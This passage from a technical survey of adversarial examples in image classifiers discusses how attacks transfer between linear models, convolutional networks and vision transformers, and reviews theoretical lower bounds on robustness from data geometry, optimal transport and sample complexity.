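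The most direct evidence for a cause in the data comes from an attack that uses no surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues shifted handwritten 3s and 7s along the difference between the two class means, by an ℓ2 distance of 4:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

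The true labels remained obvious, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. Any linear classifier that relies on the class means is sensitive to this shift. The table shows that much of this sensitivity carries over to models that could have used other features, but the convolutional network relied on the class means least.

On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, gradient attacks transferred between linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues stopped this transfer by altering two centre pixels so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this relation, because neither pixel alone indicates the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and determine the class from the sign of the product.

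Both models remained easy to fool. Ordinary gradient attacks worked on the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product worked on the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two changes. The experiment shows that two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples. Because it used artificial pixels, it does not show how often such models fail to share them on real data.

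### Models that count errors

Changing only the loss can also reduce transfer. Ordinary linear classifiers minimise a convex loss that grows as a training point moves farther onto the wrong side, so a distant outlier can pull the boundary towards itself. The 0-1 loss only counts errors. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, trained a linear model and a two-layer network with sign activations on this loss. They compared them with a linear SVM and a sigmoid network. The table gives accuracy in percent on two CIFAR-10 classes at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0625:

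| Examples made on | Linear SVM | Linear, 0-1 loss | Sigmoid network | Sign network, 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 84.2 |
| Linear SVM | 0 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
| Linear, 0-1 loss | 76.0 | 0.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Sigmoid network | 0 | 43.5 | 0.4 | 63.7 |
| Sign network, 0-1 loss | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 66.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the SVM and the sigmoid network shared almost all their adversarial examples despite belonging to different model classes, while the two linear models shared far fewer. The loss therefore predicted transfer better than the model class did. On MNIST, however, SVM examples lowered the linear 0-1 model's accuracy to 8.1%, below the SVM's own 11.9%. Xue and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 has more misclassified outliers, so the two losses orient their boundaries differently there.

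Another possible explanation is their training method, which starts with random weights, adjusts them one at a time and keeps the adjustment that removes the most errors. Weights that hardly affect the error count may keep much of their random starting value. An attack that exploits these weights can work on the model itself but not on a model with different random weights. This would explain why examples made on the linear 0-1 model barely affected any other model, including the sign network. Xue and colleagues note that the method finds different solutions from different starting points. Measuring the alignment between two linear 0-1 models trained from different starting points would help distinguish the two explanations.

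The sign network's results provide little evidence of how robust it is. Examples made on the sigmoid network reduced the sign network's accuracy more than the attack designed for it did, and Xue and colleagues concede that this attack may be weak.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested transfer between vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pretrained on very large image collections. For each pair, they used 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, ran three gradient attacks and kept the highest success rate. The table shows some of the ImageNet results at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.062, with sources in the rows and targets in the columns:

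| Source | ViT-B/16 | BiT, 152 layers | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 26.9% | 40.8% |
| BiT, 50 layers | 9.8% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Adversarial examples transferred often between the two transformers and between the two ResNets, but rarely between the transformers and the ResNets. Transfer between the ResNets and the BiT models, which are also convolutional, was about as rare as transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. Few examples transferred even between the two BiT models. Architecture therefore cannot be the only reason for weak transfer, and differences in pretraining or size may matter as much.

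Two networks can share many adversarial examples even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Mahmood and colleagues tested a defence that randomly chooses a transformer or a BiT model for each image. Their attack adds the gradients of both networks, after multiplying the transformer's gradient by a map of its attention weights. On ImageNet, it succeeded 91.8% of the time. If the defence uses each network equally often, at least 84% of the attacked images must have fooled both. Attacks on only one of the networks rarely found these shared examples.

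Better attacks have since found more of them from a single surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks on a ResNet-50 under the same conditions, with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Momentum attacks add earlier gradients to the current one, so directions that persist from step to step count for more. Variance tuning also uses gradients from points around the image, which makes the direction depend less on its exact position. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each target misclassified:

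| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| With momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 |
| GRA, a later gradient attack | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 49.7 |

All four attacks fooled ResNet-50, the source model, at least 97% of the time, so a white-box test would hardly distinguish them. Under the simplest attack, Inception-v3, a convolutional network, was about as hard to fool as Swin, a transformer. Under GRA, Swin misclassified 70.9% of the images and the original ViT misclassified 46.3%. Some of the apparent difference between architectures was therefore due to the weakness of the older attacks, although a gap remains for ViT.

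The better attacks barely changed the adversarially trained network's error rate. The rate starts high, probably because it counts every wrong label, including errors the network would make without an attack. Adversarial training tends to shrink the target's gradient, so a small change fits the account by Demontis and colleagues.

Attacks that change only a small region of an image can also transfer between architectures. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic adversarial patches, reports that patches made for convolutional object detectors also fool transformers that classify images. The study leaves a comparison with random patches to future work, so some of the errors may come simply from covering part of the image.

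### Learning from perturbations alone

If models share a sensitivity because the same fragile patterns help all of them predict the label, a new model should be able to learn from those patterns. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They gave each training image a new label and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that label. The changes were too small for a person to notice, so an image relabelled "cat" could still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and labels.

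Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images that had been perturbed to fool an existing network and relabeled with the class that network then predicted. The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, although nearly every training label looked wrong. In one version of the experiment, all images of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would repeat this mistake on the test images, so the correct answers must have come from the perturbations. Architectures that learned more from one network's perturbations were also easier to fool with adversarial examples transferred from that network, which links transfer to fragile but predictive features.

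Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year that some adversarial examples do not work this way. He constructed examples that fooled one network without transferring to others, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary images. He also trained networks to tell black images from white ones, using data with slight pixel noise and some wrong labels. Overall brightness is a robust feature that solves this task, and the data contain no fragile one. The trained networks still had adversarial examples because they had fitted noise in a finite sample.

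In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that the fragile features were much less useful to networks trained without ordinary supervised learning, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, while robust features remained useful. Ilyas and colleagues had used ordinary supervised training for both the original network and the new one, so the features the two networks share may depend on how they were trained as well as on the data.

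A successful transfer shows that both models are sensitive to the same change, provided that random changes of the same size do much less harm. It does not show why, because shared data, similar regularisation and similar pretraining can all align the gradients of two models. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one of these while keeping the others fixed, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they altered two pixels and left both model classes unchanged.

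## What the data alone force on every classifier

Some limits on robustness hold for every model class because they follow from the distribution of the data. In high-dimensional space, if a classifier makes even a few errors on clean inputs, almost every input may lie close to one of those errors. If two classes lie close together, an attacker may be able to turn inputs from both into the same image, which no classifier can label correctly for both. Either argument could explain why so many model classes are vulnerable, if its assumptions hold for real images.

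### Rare errors that are close to everything

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The squares of an input's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, and its distribution is almost normal. Suppose also that a classifier errs on every input whose first coordinate is above some value t. This cap contains 1% of the sphere when t is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.104. A typical input has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.10 away from an error, while two random inputs are about 1.41 apart.

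By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has the fewest points near it of all regions of the same size. A real classifier's errors may form another shape, but then at least as many inputs are within an attacker's reach. So if any classifier errs on 1% of this sphere, at least half of all inputs are within about 0.10 of an error, and at least 99% are within about 0.21.

For an error rate p in n dimensions, the typical distance is at most about

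Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √n.

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles this distance. But if the classifier makes no errors, the argument gives no limit.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied this case in 2018, using two classes on concentric spheres. A classifier that compares an input's length with a value halfway between the two radii makes no errors and is robust. Other classifiers can be correct on both spheres and still place the boundary badly in the gap between them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that a classifier with no errors can have adversarial examples only if the data leave part of the input space empty.

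### Versions for other data

Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues showed in 2018 that adversarial examples can be unavoidable even for a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs. They studied images that a smooth generator produces from vectors of normally distributed numbers. If a classifier gives half of these images one label and half another, at least 95% of the vectors lie within a distance of 2 of a vector whose image gets the other label, however many numbers each vector contains. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the corresponding images differ by at most 2L.

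This result counts every change of label, including correct ones, so it also applies to people's labels. A smooth generator that produces images of both cats and dogs also produces images in between, so the most any classifier can achieve is some limited distance to the boundary. The theorem is worrying only if 2L is too small for people to notice, and in that case their own labels would have to be just as fragile on these images.

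Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that no class is too concentrated anywhere. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where 1 means that the class fills the whole space evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, give the result in a corrected form. If a classifier assigns the class less than half of the space, a random input from it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with a probability of at least

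1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. On a colour photograph with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 distance of 1 averages less than one grey level per value.

Real image classes are far more concentrated than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45. A box with 3,072 such sides fills so little of the space that U must be extremely large. The formula then gives no guarantee until the typical change per pixel reaches about 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. At 96 × 96 pixels, the mean side length was only 0.05.

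The boxes may be too thin, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. But the guarantee is empty even with the widest boxes. Ambar Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a tiny volume of this kind. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

### An exact limit from pairing inputs

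How close the classes are also determines the exact limit that *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives for two equally common classes. If an input from one class is at most 2ε from an input from the other, an attacker with a budget of ε can move both to their midpoint. The classifier has to give that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong.

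Now pair all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other, leaving as little as possible in pairs more than 2ε apart. Finding the cheapest such pairing is a problem in optimal transport. If C is the share in distant pairs, the lowest possible robust error is

(1 − C) / 2.

With C = 0.5, half of the probability is in close pairs, and any classifier gets at least half of that wrong under attack. Every classifier's robust error is therefore at least 25%. This minimum falls to zero with C = 1, and with C = 0 no classifier can do better than guessing.

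Each input can appear in only one pair. If a handwritten 3 is close to two different 7s, for example, a classifier can label the whole neighbourhood "7" and misclassify only the 3. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier always reaches the limit.

They computed the lowest possible error for 2,000 training images from each of two classes per data set. The classes were 3s and 7s on MNIST, dresses and sneakers on Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses on CIFAR-10. In ℓ∞, the lowest possible error on the first two data sets was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey. On CIFAR-10 it was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

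In ℓ2, the lower limits on error rose above zero at larger budgets, but adversarially trained networks had higher error than these limits. Training stopped working at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the two CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three pairs, since it took a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to guessing. Something other than overlap between the sampled images therefore causes most of the failure on CIFAR-10 at moderate budgets.

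A limit computed from a sample is too low on average, because a classifier can adapt to the images in that sample. The full distribution may contain closer pairs that are not in the sample.

A simpler lower limit on robust error is the best possible error on randomly changed inputs, because an attacker who chooses the worst change does at least as much harm as one who picks a change at random. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates the effect of random changes on two artificial data sets with overlapping classes. The lowest possible error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other.

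### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Even where a fairly robust classifier exists, it may not be the most accurate one on clean inputs. Suppose two classes have normally distributed features with variance 1. One strong feature has a mean of 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, and 100 weak features have means of 0.2 and −0.2. The table gives the error of two linear classifiers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for the attack:

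| Features used | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted by their means | 0.23% | 31% |
| Strong feature only | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The weak features improve clean accuracy because their small contributions add up. But an attacker can shift each one by more than its mean, which removes or reverses its information. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that for Gaussian classes like these, the best robust classifier is linear and ignores every feature whose mean is within the attacker's budget. So no model of any type can have an error under attack below 4.5% on this data, and the classifier that reaches this limit makes ten times as many clean errors as the one most accurate on clean data.

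*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) constructs a more extreme case, in which the most accurate classifier has almost no clean error but a robust error of at least 50%. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used data with one strong feature and many weak ones to argue that accuracy and robustness may be inherently opposed.

### How far apart images lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images are close enough together for such a conflict. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class in ℓ∞. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set:

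| Data | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances exceed 2ε, so C is 1 for these samples and the transport limit is zero. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest image would label all these samples correctly under any attack within the budget.

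Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. They point out that the classes in the example by Tsipras and colleagues overlap, unlike these image classes, and that their result requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the gap between the class means.

However, separation alone doesn't show that anyone can learn a robust classifier. If all the images in a data set are far apart, including those of the same class, the classes would remain separated even if the labels were random. A classifier could then fit those labels robustly and still be no better than guessing on new images. The measurements rule out one possible obstacle at the usual budgets, but they don't show how much data it takes to find a robust classifier.

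In their own experiments, the training methods that produced the most robust networks also left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout narrowed the gaps for two of these methods. That fits the idea that robust training suffers from a shortage of data.

### Too few examples to find a robust classifier

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require much more data than ordinary learning. In their Gaussian setting, the two classes have opposite means μ and −μ, and the learner has to estimate μ from labelled examples.

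Suppose there are 10,000 features with variance 1, and each entry of μ is drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. A learner that knew μ could classify almost perfectly, even under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1. With only one training example, the best learner has a clean error of about 0.004% but an error of about 43% under attack, according to Bhagoji and colleagues' exact formula. No model class or training method can do better on average.

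With one example, the learner's best estimates of the entries of μ have a typical size of 0.04. Clean accuracy is high because 10,000 weak pieces of evidence add up, but most are smaller than the budget, so the attacker can cancel them. The learner needs nine examples to bring the error under attack below 0.004%.

The gap widens as the number of features d grows. Schmidt and colleagues made the entries of μ shrink as d grows, so that one example remained enough for good clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly in proportion to ε²d, or to √d if ε is a fixed fraction of the typical entry of μ. Their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of log d, which Bhagoji and colleagues' exact analysis removes.

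These calculations show that a data set can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one, even though a robust classifier exists. They don't give the number of photographs required, because image classes are not two Gaussian clouds.

### Images with a known best classifier

To separate the effect of the data from that of training, Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, created realistic images for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class of images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and MNIST. Each Gaussian was concentrated near a flat surface with 10 dimensions for faces and 6 for digits. They drew new training and test images from these mixtures, so they knew the exact likelihood of each image under both classes. The images were slightly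 blurred but varied.

They made 15 two-class tasks, 12 with faces and 3 with digits. In the symmetric version of each task, every Gaussian had the same small amount of noise around its surface. If the noise is small enough and the surfaces have similar spreads, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest surface. When surfaces of different classes are at least D apart in ℓ2, a perturbation shorter than D/2 can't change which class is nearest, regardless of the number of pixels.

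It also doesn't conflict with the sphere argument. For two round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ whose means are D apart, a typical input is 2.33σ from the boundary when the error rate is 1%. If D is much larger than σ, errors are so rare that the boundary can be far away.

In the asymmetric version, Richardson and Weiss gave each class an additional component with much more noise. One class can then be far more spread out than the other in some direction, which moves the optimal boundary close to the narrower class. In telling male from female faces, the mean ℓ2 change that fooled the optimal classifier was 0.9 with asymmetric data and 3.3 with symmetric data. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 clearly altered the face.

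An accurate classifier can be robust even when the optimal classifier is fragile. Suppose both classes are centred at zero in 100 dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 per feature. Typical inputs have lengths of 0.1 and 10, and the optimal boundary is at a length of about 0.3. A boundary at a length of 5 would also make almost no errors, but an attacker would need a change of nearly 5 instead of 0.2. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) likewise notes that the best classifier under attack may differ considerably from the Bayes-optimal one.

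The main experiment used the symmetric data, where the optimal classifier was both accurate and robust. Convolutional networks learned accurate but fragile classifiers on all 15 tasks. On the task of telling smiling faces from others, the mean ℓ2 length of a successful perturbation was 3.14 for the optimal classifier, 2.23 for an RBF support vector machine, 0.86 for the convolutional network and 0.58 for a linear support vector machine.

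The RBF machine learned from the same data as the network, so neither the distribution nor a shortage of examples can explain the network's fragility. Training on up to a million images didn't make the network significantly more robust, nor did changing its width or depth. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, made the network robust at only one of the settings tested, and there its clean accuracy fell well below that of the optimal classifier and the RBF machine.

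We can't tell from this comparison whether the architecture or the training made the network fragile, because the network and the RBF machine differ in both. Training is a plausible cause, since gradient descent can converge to fragile solutions even where robust ones exist. The linear machine, like the RBF machine, was trained to favor a large margin, but it was still fragile because no linear boundary comes close to the optimal one on these tasks.

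The perturbation sizes for the RBF machines are less certain than those for the optimal classifier, which has a theoretical guarantee. They are averages over successful attacks, and gradient attacks can miss small perturbations when the kernel has a short length scale. Richardson and Weiss report that the successful changes were visible and meaningful, but this doesn't rule out smaller ones. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* provides separate evidence, since its software proved more robustness for RBF machines than earlier work had proved for a small adversarially trained network. But both figures are lower bounds, so the network's may be lower only because the proof was weaker.

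Richardson and Weiss found the same order of robustness on real CelebA photographs and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the 2026 kernel comparison also favoured kernel machines on Fashion-MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, the RBF machines were on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional networks, so part of their robustness there may have come from a trade-off with clean accuracy.

### More pixels, smaller changes

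Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how robustness changes with image size. They shrank large photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, so that the content stayed the same, and trained 192 networks to recognise vegetable seeds, recognise food or identify which AI generator had made an image. They used four architectures, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, image compression or denoising.

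For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their results into a typical change per pixel value, in grey levels out of 255, and a total ℓ2 change:

| Task | Per pixel, 64 × 64 | Per pixel, 400 × 400 | ℓ2, 64 × 64 | ℓ2, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
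| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Larger images were easier to attack as measured by change per pixel, the study's measure, but harder as measured by total ℓ2 change. The ℓ2 change grew 1.3 to 2.6 times, but would have grown 6.25 times if the per-pixel change had stayed constant. Forcing a network to choose a particular wrong class took about two to four times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack.

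These results resemble the effect of dimension that the theorems predict, but the same study found that image classes are too concentrated for Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to be useful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

As with duplicated pixels, a larger image doesn't by itself make a classifier easier to fool. A classifier for large images could shrink them to 64 × 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels and then apply the most robust network for that size. It would be at least as robust per pixel as that network, but it would also have that network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower. The networks trained on large images probably gained some of their accuracy from fine detail that small changes can alter. This would also explain why the drop was largest for identifying image generators, a task that depends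 on faint traces in the image.
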